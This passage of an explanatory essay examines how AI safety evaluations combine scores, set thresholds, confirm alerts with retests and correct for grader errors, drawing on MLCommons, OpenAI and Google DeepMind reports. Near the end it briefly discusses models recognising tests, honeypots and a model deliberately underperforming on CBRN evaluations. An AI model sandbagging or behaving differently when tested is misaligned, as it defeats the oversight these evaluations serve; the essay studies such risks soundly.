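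The mean of the worst three brings back much of the noise of the maximum, because the worst three tend to include unlucky categories. It gives 19% false alarms and 78% detection, about what the any-category rule would give with a threshold between six and seven failures. It also catches Model B partly by chance. Model B's true failure rates in its worst three categories are 8%, 2% and 2%, which average 4%, so with enough prompts the rule would always clear it. The rule makes more sense for an evaluator worried about moderate weaknesses in several categories at once.

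A floor for each category reintroduces noise only if it is close to the failure rates that acceptable models show by chance. A floor set at a 10% failure rate almost never flags Model A and misses Model B in 72% of runs, but it reliably stops a model like C. The average is needed to detect weakness spread over many categories. A model that fails 6% of the time in every category is unacceptable in all of them, and the average flags it in about 97% of runs, compared with 80% for the floor alone. If the floor were set at a 95% pass rate, the average would be redundant, because any model that passed every category would have an average failure rate below 5%.

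### MLCommons: from the lowest grade to a pooled rate

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, has used two different rules for setting an overall grade in successive versions of its safety benchmark. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, a trial with 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories. The benchmark grades a system in each category from low to high risk, mostly by comparing its rate of unsafe responses with that of a reference model. A rate at least four times the reference model's is graded high risk. The overall grade is the worst of the seven. Vidgen and colleagues chose this rule to avoid overstating a system's safety. They also considered using the most frequent grade.

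Of the 13 anonymised systems tested, five received a high-risk grade overall. Three were high risk in every category, so any sensible rule for combining the categories would have given them the same overall grade. The other two had a better grade in at least one category, so a more lenient rule could have improved their overall grade.

The current benchmark, AILuminate, covers 12 hazards. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the overall grade and each hazard's grade both depend on the percentage of responses that violate its standard. The overall grade therefore pools responses across hazards. On MLCommons' grading scale, a "Good" system has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference system, and a "Poor" one has more than three times as many.

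The dilution formula applies to this scale too. Suppose all 12 hazards have the same number of prompts and the reference system violates the standard equally often in each. A system that matches the reference in 11 hazards could produce up to seven times as many violations in the twelfth and still be "Good" overall, since (11 + 7)/12 = 1.5, even though its grade for that hazard would be "Poor". Under the v0.5 rule, the same results would make the system high risk overall.

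MLCommons publishes the hazard grades beside the overall grade, so a careful reader could find the problem. In *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons also tells users not to rely solely on the benchmark for safety assessments. The paper on version 1.0, *AILuminate* (2025), lists ways the benchmark could mislead people. The remedies it marks as not adopted include drawing attention to groups of prompts with systematically worse scores and avoiding aggregation across different groups.

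Pooling reduces the considerable variance that comes from choosing a limited set of prompts, but not the error from automatic graders. MLCommons acknowledges both problems.

Broader ratings can dilute a weakness in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies rather than models, gave Anthropic and OpenAI each a C+ overall but a D for existential safety. The Cloud Security Alliance's RiskRubric (2026) rates AI models, using a formula to combine six dimensions, including safety, transparency and reputation, into one score and grade.

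### A dashboard with two scoring rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) presents an unofficial dashboard that scores 18 models on these risks, using 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Higher scores are safer. The software rewrites each item in four ways, for example by changing its wording or tone, and places it in a simulated deployment. Users can view either an average across all these conditions or a worst-case score.

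The worst-case score takes the model's lowest result on each item, then averages these minimums. It lowers the models' scores by 14 to 37 points. The three safest and the five least safe models keep their ranks, but some of those in between change rank. Llama 3.1 8B has an average score of 72.4, almost the same as Google's Gemma 4 31B. Llama's worst-case score is 35.8 and Gemma's is 50.3, which moves Llama from eleventh place to thirteenth.

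Part of any such fall comes from taking a minimum. If a model handles each of an item's five conditions correctly 90% of the time, independently, it handles all five correctly only 59% of the time. A model that always failed on the same 10% of items would score 90% under both rules. A large gap between the two scores therefore indicates inconsistent behaviour, which matters if users can simply rephrase a refused request. However, the gap can also come from faulty rewrites, because a single rewrite that changes the request can determine an item's worst-case score. In a blind check by one human rater, 83% of the sampled rewrites preserved the original harm, but only 67% of those for manipulation did.

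The dashboard takes the worst case only within an item, so averaging can still hide a bad score on a benchmark or category. In the view that Emmerson and colleagues reproduce, Google's models score 97.2 on a benchmark of direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, but 24.6 on another whose requests are specific enough to be operationally useful. The average for weapons is 60.9, which earns a B−.

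Averaging across the four risks also affects the ranking of companies. xAI scores 59.6 overall and Z.ai 59.3, but xAI's lowest category score is 41.4 and Z.ai's is 48.1, so ranking companies by their lowest score would put Z.ai ahead.

Users can also include a model's general capability, on the reasoning that a capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. The dashboard combines the safety score s and a capability score c in a weighted geometric mean, s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w, where the user sets w. If w is 0.5, a model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 50 gets 67. A less safe but less capable model, with scores of 70 and 20, gets 75. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to try the dashboard. Seventeen said they could tell which scoring rule it was showing, but only ten said they understood what the score does not represent.

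### An aggregate score against an alert threshold

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a release decision based partly on an aggregate score. To test whether the model could automate AI research, the company used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take human engineers several hours, but left out two that require internet access.

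For most of the remaining five tasks, Google DeepMind repeatedly sampled 16 of 24 attempts and took the best score in each sample. This represents an agent that spends 32 hours on a task in two-hour attempts and keeps its best result. For one task, the Scaling Law Experiment, Google DeepMind used the mean because the agent can't see its scores and so can't choose its best attempt.

Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the earlier Gemini 2.5 models on two of the five tasks and similarly on the others. Google DeepMind reported that the aggregate was still substantially below the alert threshold and concluded that the model had not reached the critical levels for AI research. If the tasks had equal weights and the earlier models had scored the same on all five, doubling two of the scores would have raised the average by 40%.

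Whether that dilution matters depends on the risk. One critical level is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities. A model that excels at two tasks and struggles with three can't do that, so the average is a reasonable guide. It may even overstate the danger, since the model's weakest skill limits what it can do alone. The other level is the ability to substantially accelerate AI progress. A model could conceivably contribute to that by being very good at a few important tasks, and an average is less suited to detecting this. Google DeepMind argues that a model with low scores on RE-Bench is unlikely to accelerate progress meaningfully, because RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of researchers' work.

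### Comparing two versions of a model

Averages are most useful for comparing two versions of one model. If both versions are tested on the same prompts with the same grader, many biases affect them equally and largely cancel. The average can then reveal changes too small to detect in any single category. Suppose a new version of Model A fails 3% of the time in every category instead of 2%. Within one category, that is one more failure per 100 prompts, which is well within the noise. Across the whole suite, the change is about two standard errors, even if the errors in the two versions are independent.

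The defence fails when categories move in opposite directions. Suppose instead that the new version fails 8% of the time in one category and 1.5% in the other 19. The average improves from 2.0% to 1.8%, although the new version is unacceptable and the old one was not. If one of m equally weighted categories rises by d points and the others each fall by d/(m − 1) points, the average stays the same. Here, a fall of about a third of a point in each of the other categories offsets a rise of six. Developers often retrain models to fix particular weaknesses, so mixed changes like this are quite plausible.

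Comparing the categories separately would reveal the six-point rise, but not reliably with 100 prompts per category. At that size, six points is only about two standard errors of the difference, and an evaluator who makes 20 such comparisons will see some large differences by chance. With 400 prompts per category, six points is about four standard errors. The weights must also stay the same between versions, or a change in the mix of prompts could be mistaken for a change in the model.

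## Requiring several tests to agree, or a second test to confirm

The any-category rule raises false alarms because a chance positive in one category is enough to flag a model. An evaluator can instead wait for more evidence, either by requiring positive tests in several categories or by retesting the category that tested positive. These options work very differently because only a retest measures the same harm again.

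### Rules that need k of m tests

A k-of-m rule flags a model when at least k of its m tests are positive. The any-category rule is the case k = 1, and a rule that requires every test to be positive is the case k = m. If the tests are independent and each is positive with probability p, then

P(flag) = Σ C(m, j) p^j (1 − p)^(m − j), summed from j = k to j = m,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of m. The table applies this to three tests of the same danger. Each test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and gives a false positive on an acceptable one 5% of the time.

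| The rule flags the model when | Dangerous model flagged | Acceptable model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one test is positive | 99% | 14% |
| At least two tests are positive | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three tests are positive | 51% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three tests to flag a model almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses a dangerous model about half the time. With ten such tests, all ten would flag a dangerous model only 11% of the time. To keep overall detection at 80%, each of the ten would need to detect the model 98% of the time.

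These figures change if the tests are not independent. Each of the three tests misses the dangerous model in 20% of runs, so by the union bound at most 60% of runs contain a miss, and all three tests detect the model in at least 40%. They all detect it in at most 80% of runs, which happens when they miss it in the same runs.

Requiring two out of three tests to agree looks like a good compromise in the table only because every test there can detect the danger. In the invented suite, each category covers a different harm. Model B is dangerous in one category, so results from the other 19 can support that finding only by chance.

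| Categories that must record five failures | Rule flags Model A | Rule flags Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 65% | 97% |
| 2 of 20 | 27% | 59% |
| 3 of 20 | 8% | 23% |

Setting a stricter threshold for each category works much better. Flagging the model when any category records six failures also gives a 27% false alarm rate, but catches Model B in 87% of runs. Requiring seven failures lowers the false alarm rate to 8% and the detection rate to 72%. Under the two-category rule, even Model C, which fails 60% of the time in one category, passes in 37% of runs. In the other 63%, the rule flags it only because a category with an acceptable failure rate has also reached the threshold by chance.

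Requiring several categories to agree makes more sense if the evaluator is looking for moderate weakness across many of them. If four categories have a true failure rate of exactly 5% and the rest 2%, the three-category rule flags the model in 66% of runs and the seven-failure rule in 68%. With eight categories at 5%, the three-category rule flags it in 95% of runs and the seven-failure rule in 89%.

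Correlation between categories lowers the any-category rule's false-alarm rate, but it can raise the rate for a k-of-m rule. If the 20 categories form five groups of four, and the four in each group always test positive together, the three-category rule's false-alarm rate on Model A rises from 8% to 23%, because one chance event now produces four positive tests.

### When the harm needs every skill

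Requiring every test to be positive makes sense when the harm depends on every skill the suite tests. Suppose an attack requires a model to find a software flaw, exploit it and then stay hidden. A model that lacks one of these skills can't carry out the attack, so clearing it is correct.

Such a rule also needs no correction for the number of tests. If a model lacks a skill, the rule can raise a false alarm only if the test for that skill gives a false positive. If that test has a 5% false-positive rate, the rule's false-alarm rate is at most 5%, regardless of how many tests there are or how they depend on one another. The 0.01% in the first table applies to a model that lacks all three skills. For a model that lacks only one, the rate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05, or 3.2%.

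Requiring several tests to agree before flagging a model is dangerous when any one skill is enough to cause harm. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is a threat even if it can't help with hacking. An evaluator who required positive results in both areas would clear it.

Many cases fall in between, because a person can supply a skill that the model lacks. An attacker who already knows how to stay hidden may need a model only to find and exploit flaws. So whether the model must supply every skill for the harm to occur depends on who is using it.

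### OpenAI's High level for cyber capability

OpenAI uses a rule of this kind to decide whether a model has reached its High level for cyber capability, which requires additional safeguards. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) defines High as removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI studied past incidents in which either route led to severe harm and found that every one required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery.

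OpenAI matches each skill with a test. Professional capture-the-flag challenges are contest problems in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. In CVE-Bench, the model must find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. Cyber Range is a set of multi-step attacks on simulated networks.

OpenAI calls excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. A shortfall on any one test rules High out, but a model that excels on all three may still fall below High because each test leaves something out. The simulated networks, for example, lack the defences and monitoring that could disrupt a real attack.

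In December 2025, OpenAI decided that GPT-5.2-Codex, a model for programming, was not consistent enough to be rated High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published seven weeks later, describes that model's successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, as the first model to pass every threshold on all three tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but treated it as High because the company could not rule this out.

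| | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | OpenAI's best result so far | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range (15 scenarios) | 53% | 80% |
| OpenAI's decision | Below High | Treated as High |

The rule depends heavily on the claim that severe harm requires all three skills. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach High in two ways, and a model might automate the discovery of vulnerabilities while still making frequent mistakes. OpenAI argues that even occasional mistakes, if they form a consistent pattern, are incompatible with operations on the scale it has in mind. This is plausible for an attack that runs without supervision, but less so if a skilled attacker checks the model's output and discards the errors.

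The rule also means that underestimating a model on any single test could make the verdict too low. For example, infrastructure problems limited OpenAI to 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges. If a model happened to do unusually badly on those 34, that result alone could keep it below High.

### How far noise could explain the changed verdict

OpenAI ran each CVE-Bench challenge three times, for a total of 102 attempts per model. The scores of 87% and 90% correspond to about 89 and 92 successes. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points. If the two models were equally capable, the newer one would then have at least three more successes about 29% of the time.

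OpenAI describes the performance of GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench as comparable, although CVE-Bench tests consistency, the skill GPT-5.2-Codex lacked. OpenAI gives no number for the threshold. If the threshold lay between the two models' scores and GPT-5.3-Codex had a true success rate of 90%, it would fall back to 89 successes or fewer in about 22% of reruns. This calculation may overstate the variation between runs, because a model might solve some challenges every time and others never, but the gap between the scores is still small.

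Chance is a less likely explanation for the Cyber Range results. A model passes a scenario if at least one of its 16 trials succeeds. GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, with seven in common. Even in the noisiest case, where each of the other eight scenarios was a coin toss for both models, the newer model would have finished four or more scenarios ahead only about 4% of the time. One of GPT-5.2-Codex's passes came through an unintended route that OpenAI has since closed, so the real gap may be wider.

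The way the models worked supports this reading. In one scenario, the model has to notice that a server is running a modified program, find a copy of it, work out how it functions and exploit it. According to OpenAI, earlier models succeeded only when given the necessary memory addresses, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them.

Comparing percentages between the two system cards would be misleading because OpenAI added four scenarios in between. The same model, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed 73% of the original 11 scenarios but 53% of the 15. The older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 82% of the original set and stayed below High, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of the larger set. A fixed percentage threshold would therefore have meant something different for each set.

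Results from Irregular, a security company, show that how a test is run can matter as much as which tasks it uses. In the February comparison, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of simulated network attacks and GPT-5.2-Codex in 68%. The December card reported 79% for GPT-5.2-Codex under a different set-up, an 11-point difference for the same model, compared with the three-point gap on CVE-Bench. Irregular also found GPT-5.3-Codex slightly worse at vulnerability research, at 72% against 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

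The rule requires both better end-to-end attacks and greater consistency, and the evidence for better attacks is much stronger. This would be a weak basis for concluding that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but OpenAI's standard was only that it could no longer rule High out. A noisy result close to a threshold is a good reason not to rule it out.

### The Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next level, Critical, differs in that a model needs to meet only one of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

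A second condition adds another way to raise a false alarm, as an extra category does in the invented suite. The risk is small if the evidence is a working exploit that experts have checked, because a model can't break into a system through sampling error. Meeting either condition is still hard, since each combines several requirements.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, while testing continued. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level.

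OpenAI's description of what Astra can do closely follows the zero-day condition, although the company doesn't say which condition Astra met. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, in which experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found and exploited flaws in the operating system within 12 hours, gaining higher privileges on the machine.

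Not every result agreed. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If OpenAI had required every test to agree, as it does for High, this result could have kept Astra below Critical. A definition that needs only one condition lets the evaluator rely on the strongest evidence. The evaluator must still judge whether the systems Astra broke into amount to "many" hardened ones.

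### Confirming an alert with a retest

OpenAI restricted Astra on suspicion and reached a final decision 25 days later. Other developers also separate an early warning from the final decision. Frontier Model Forum members specify a point at which cyber capabilities may call for further assessment, stronger safeguards or both, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

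With a two-stage rule, the evaluator can do this and calculate the error rates. In the invented suite, the evaluator runs the usual 100 prompts in each category, then uses 100 new prompts to retest every category with five or more failures. The rule flags the model only if a retested category has at least five failures again.

Each of Model A's categories trips the first test with probability 0.051. If the retest is independent, the category trips both with probability 0.051², or 0.0026. Across 20 categories,

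1 − (1 − 0.0026)^20 = 0.05,

so the false-alarm rate falls from 65% to about 5%. Model B's bad category trips each test 91% of the time, and 0.91² is 0.83, so the rule still catches it in 83% of runs. A single test with a stricter level can't match this. At seven failures it catches the bad category 70% of the time with 8% false alarms.

The improvement requires few extra prompts because the evaluator runs them only in categories where there is reason for suspicion. On average, one of Model A's categories needs a retest, which adds about 100 prompts to the original 2,000. Spreading those prompts over the whole suite would add only five to each category.

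The retest can't catch a danger the first test missed. If the first test detects the danger with probability d₁ and the retest with probability d₂, the rule detects it with probability d₁ × d₂, which is never more than d₁. It therefore helps to set a low alert threshold for the first test and use a larger retest to remove the extra false positives. In the table, a retest on 400 prompts confirms the alert at 20 failures, still a 5% rate.

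| Procedure | False alarms on Model A | Model B's bad category caught | Average prompts for Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, flag at 5 failures | 65% | 91% | 2,000 |
| 100 prompts, flag at 8 failures | 2% | 55% | 2,000 |
| Alert at 5 failures, retest on 100 | 5% | 83% | 2,100 |
| Alert at 4 failures, retest on 400 | under 0.1% | 96% | 3,100 |
| Alert at 3 failures, retest on 400 | 0.1% | 98% | 4,600 |
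| 400 prompts in every category, flag at 20 failures | under 1% | 99% | 8,000 |

When four failures in a category trigger a retest, the evaluator catches almost as many dangerous categories as by testing every category with 400 prompts, with less than half as much testing. The reduction is smaller for a model with many borderline categories, because more categories need a retest.

### Why the retest needs fresh prompts

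When one of Model A's categories triggers an alert, it has had 5.4 failures on average, but fresh prompts from the same category would produce two on average. If the evaluator reuses the old prompts, part of the bad luck that caused the alert carries over into the second test.

In the extreme case, the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way and fails on 2% of all possible prompts. Retesting with the same 100 prompts would then reproduce every failure and confirm every alert, so the false-alarm rate would stay at 65%. If the model's answers vary between attempts, retesting with the same prompts removes some false positives, but not those caused by an unlucky choice of prompts.

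Adding the new results to the old ones causes a milder version of the same problem. If the evaluator pools both sets and flags the category for at least ten failures in 200 prompts, the same 5% rate, the false-alarm rate is about 10%, twice that of the retest alone. Pooling can still work if the threshold accounts for how the category was selected. With a threshold of 11 failures in 200, the false-alarm rate falls to about 4% and the rule catches Model B's bad category 88% of the time, both slightly better than the simple retest. The evaluator should choose that threshold before seeing the retest results.

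For a capability test, the tasks should also be new to the model, because repeating a test it may have seen in training cannot distinguish skill from memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had encountered some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered two zero-days during the test.

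Fresh prompts still have to represent the same risk. If the new set is easier or harder than the old one, the retest measures something slightly different, and we can no longer infer its error rates from the first test.

### Flaws that both tests share

Squaring the false-positive rate is valid only if the two tests err independently. The faulty grader from the earlier example wrongly fails one in 100 safe responses, so each of Model A's categories trips 18% of the time. If the same grader scores the retest, a category trips both tests about 3% of the time, and the false-alarm rate is about 48% instead of 5%.

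A more serious fault can make a retest useless. If each category has a 1% chance of containing a fault that always produces at least five false failures in 100 prompts, the chance that at least one of the 20 categories has one is 18%. Retesting with the same grader and the same kind of prompt would confirm the false result every time, so the false-alarm rate can't fall below 18%.

Shared flaws can also hide a danger. If the evaluator's software prevents an agent from using an important tool, the agent may fail both the original test and the repeat. The second failure would look like independent evidence that the model is weak, although both failures have the same cause.

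To guard against this, the evaluator should change whatever might be at fault in the first test. A human could grade the retest, for example, or another team could write its prompts. But the more the second test differs from the first, the harder it is to interpret a disagreement. If a model fails the first test and passes a very different second one, the first result may be a false positive, or the model may be dangerous in a way that only the first test measures.

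### Gemini 3 Pro's cyber alert

Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro raises this problem, because the company followed an alert with a harder test instead of repeating the original one. The original test has 50 cyber challenges, 12 of them hard. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the hard ones, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. The company counted two solutions that used unintended shortcuts, after experts concluded that the model could probably have solved those challenges properly.

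Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 out of 12 put it above the alert threshold. Google DeepMind then tested it on 13 newer challenges, which it had developed because it expected the original set to become too easy for models. Most of the original challenges test one step of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The new ones simulate a whole attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google DeepMind concluded from these preliminary results that the model was below the critical level.

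The new challenges are more useful than a simple retest because they more directly measure how much the model's skills would help in a realistic attack, which was still uncertain. The alert was unlikely to be a chance result, since the model had solved nearly every hard challenge, and a retest on new but similar tasks would probably have confirmed it.

A challenge that counts as solved only when the model finishes every stage applies an all-of-m rule within a single test. If a model completes each of four stages 80% of the time, independently, it completes all four only 41% of the time. At 30% per stage, it completes all four less than 1% of the time, although it could still be useful in each stage. A model that scores 0 out of 13 could also still have a true success rate above zero.

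Google defines the critical level as giving enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, so a model could reach it without completing an attack alone. Google DeepMind says its cyber tests are meant to estimate how much a model would reduce attackers' costs, and it treats partial automation as one way to reduce them. A model that did most of an attack but left one stage to a person might save the attacker a great deal of work and still score zero. Results for individual stages would show whether this applies to Gemini 3 Pro.

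Besides these scores, Google DeepMind relied on its cyber experts' review of the results and on outside testers, who also found that the model struggled with hard tasks. The company kept protective measures in place because the model had crossed the alert threshold, so some protection would have remained even if the second-stage verdict had been wrong.

An alert that every new model triggers provides little information. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already crossed the cyber alert threshold. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro also crossed it, again without reaching the critical level, according to the Google text quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. If the first test is always positive, the second alone determines the verdict, and the combined rule is no more reliable than the second test.

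Google's framework allows the company to change the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This could make the alert useful again. But it also means that when one model crosses the threshold, the next may face a more lenient one, so Google needs strong evidence that the critical level is still distant. The framework also provides for changes when rapid progress makes the safety margin too small.

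### The reversal on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and Google couldn't at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Google DeepMind later reported that further analysis had confirmed the model had not reached that level. The statement doesn't describe that analysis, so outsiders can't judge whether it provided new evidence or a new interpretation of the old results.

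Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) dates from August, and Google adopted the third version of its framework in September. The new version puts more emphasis on how much additional harm a model would cause in the real world, and less on its capabilities in isolation.

Under this version, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold, although Deep Think, the previous best model, had triggered the alert under the earlier standard. Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than Deep Think on a set of biology questions and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google DeepMind argues that the new threshold better reflects real harm, and it found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers generally lacked the novelty and detail that attackers would need. But the two alert results can't show whether the risk fell, because the company applied different standards.

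A confirmation stage has a known error rate only if the evaluator fixes the follow-up test and its significance level in advance. Suppose an evaluator runs one analysis after another following an alert, and clears the model as soon as one looks reassuring. The evaluator then flags the model only if every analysis is positive, which is an all-of-m rule. With three independent analyses that each detect a dangerous model 80% of the time, the evaluator would clear a dangerous model about half the time. Nothing in Google DeepMind's account indicates that this happened with Deep Think, but a reader would need to see the planned procedure to rule it out.

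Google makes an unclear result less of a problem by treating uncertainty as a separate verdict. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it records this and applies protective measures, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. In April 2026, Google also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harms that are significant but less than severe, including one for CBRN risks. These levels are lower than the critical ones, but a model that reaches one needs its own risk assessment, whereas crossing an alert threshold mainly prompts a closer look.

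Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses CBRN risks against both the critical and the tracked levels. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi notes that Google's summary of the assessment could not rule out various thresholds, and that the model recognises tests much more often than its predecessors. Google's report includes a section on whether the model deliberately underperforms in CBRN tests. If a model did so, a confirming test with fresh tasks wouldn't help, because the model could underperform in both tests.

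## Showing that a failure can happen

The rules so far compare a failure rate or a score with a level, which takes many attempts. Some decisions depend instead on whether a model can do something at all. For example, Astra's working attack on the official release of a browser was enough to show that it could attack that browser, regardless of its success rate.

If a model does X once, the claim that it never does X is false, no matter how many attempts it took. Corrections for multiple testing, such as Bonferroni's, are unnecessary here. They guard against an acceptable model looking unacceptable by chance, but a model that never writes working exploits can't produce one by chance. The evaluator should still report the number of attempts, because it affects how much effort an attacker would need.

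One failure disproves the claim that a model never fails, but not the claim that it fails less than once in a million attempts. In the invented suite, four failures in 100 prompts don't count against a category. A single failure settles the verdict only if one occurrence is unacceptable or if the level is defined by what the model can do. For many dangerous abilities, one success is enough, because an attacker can often discard the failed attempts and use the one that worked.

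### Lower bounds on capability

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a completed task "conclusively establishes" a capability. The completed task sets a lower bound on what the model can do, and therefore on what its developer must protect against. They also argue that tests can't set an upper bound, because a better method may show that the model can do more.

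On a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding (the software and tools through which a model acts), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Both results were valid lower bounds on what the model could do, but it would have been a mistake to treat the first as an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart see the same asymmetry in honeypots, which are staged situations where a model could apparently cause harm unnoticed. Bad behaviour in a honeypot shows that a model is misaligned, but good behaviour is only weak evidence that it is aligned, because the model may have recognised the test.

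The argument is sound for the task itself, but extending it to a real threat requires assuming that the task represents that threat. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge this, but they mainly worry that a model will do better in the real world than in the test. It could also do worse. OpenAI notes that its simulated networks contain fewer distracting details than real ones, which makes the best route of attack easier to find. Its capture-the-flag problems test isolated skills along attack paths scripted in advance, so a model that solves them may still be unable to attack a company.

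The gap is wider in biology. GPT-5.2-Codex beat the median expert score of 22.1% on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Its score is a lower bound on its ability to answer such questions, but laboratory work also depends on practical skills that are hard to put into words. Google DeepMind describes model evaluations as "often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where such skills matter, so it also considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work with or without help from language models.

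An evaluator can address this doubt by making the task more realistic or the claim narrower. For example, a single success can prove the narrow claim that "the model took over a simulated network that had no defenders."

### False successes among many attempts

All of this assumes that the success was real. Suppose a grader wrongly reports success in 1% of failed attempts. In 10,000 attempts, it will report about 100 successes even if the model never succeeds. If the model's true success rate is 1 in 100,000, the expected number of real successes is 0.1, so in about 90% of such sets of 10,000 attempts, every reported success is false.

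Let r be the true success rate, s the chance that the grader recognises a real success, and f the chance that it reports a success when the attempt failed. The share of reported successes that are real is

share real = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f).

If r is 1 in 100,000, f is 1% and the grader never misses a success, the share is 0.1%. The count of reported successes doesn't help either, because it varies by about ten from one run to the next, which is far too much to reveal a difference of 0.1.

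If a second check has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, s and f are each squared:

share real after two checks = rs² / (rs² + (1 − r)f²).

Each check multiplies the odds that a reported success is real by s/f, which is 100 here.

| True success rate | Real after one check | Real after two checks | Real after three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
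| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

Extra checks have a cost, because each can reject a real success. If each recognises 90% of real successes, only 73% pass all three.

A true instance needs no correction for the number of attempts, but more attempts require a more reliable confirmation. A second check with a 1% error rate will approve, on average, one of the 100 false successes. On a model that never succeeds, the evaluator would therefore wrongly confirm at least one success in 63% of runs. Reducing that to 5% requires a second check that approves only about one false success in 2,000. Few automated graders are that accurate, but the first grader has already reduced 10,000 attempts to about 100, which experts can examine closely.

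As with retests, a second check helps much less if it shares a flaw with the first. If that flaw causes half of the 100 false successes, about 50 remain instead of one.

### Measured errors of automated graders

The 1% error rate is optimistic. Three recent papers compared an automated grader's labels with human judgements of the same responses. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studies agents that remember earlier tasks, *SARSteer* (2025) covers models that accept audio, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) examines how a request's language and time frame affect safety.

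| Human check | Responses | Unsafe according to humans | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Unsafe responses missed | Flagged responses that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 855 | 21% | 17% | 1% | 61% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 37% | 14% | 2% | 81% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 72% | 13% | 13% | 94% |

The last paper reports error rates of 3.7% and 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 responses. Both rates are about 13% when one is calculated as a share of the safe responses and the other as a share of the unsafe responses.

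The final column varies mostly because the samples contained different shares of unsafe responses. The three graders wrongly flagged safe responses at similar rates. If only one response in 1,000 were unsafe, fewer than 1% of each grader's flags would be correct. A grader with 94% precision in a validation sample can therefore be almost useless for finding rare failures.

In all 43 false flags in *SARSteer*, the model refused the request, then added harmless material on the same subject, such as advice on prevention. The grader flagged these responses because of their subject. A second grader that also flags responses because of their subject would make the same mistake.

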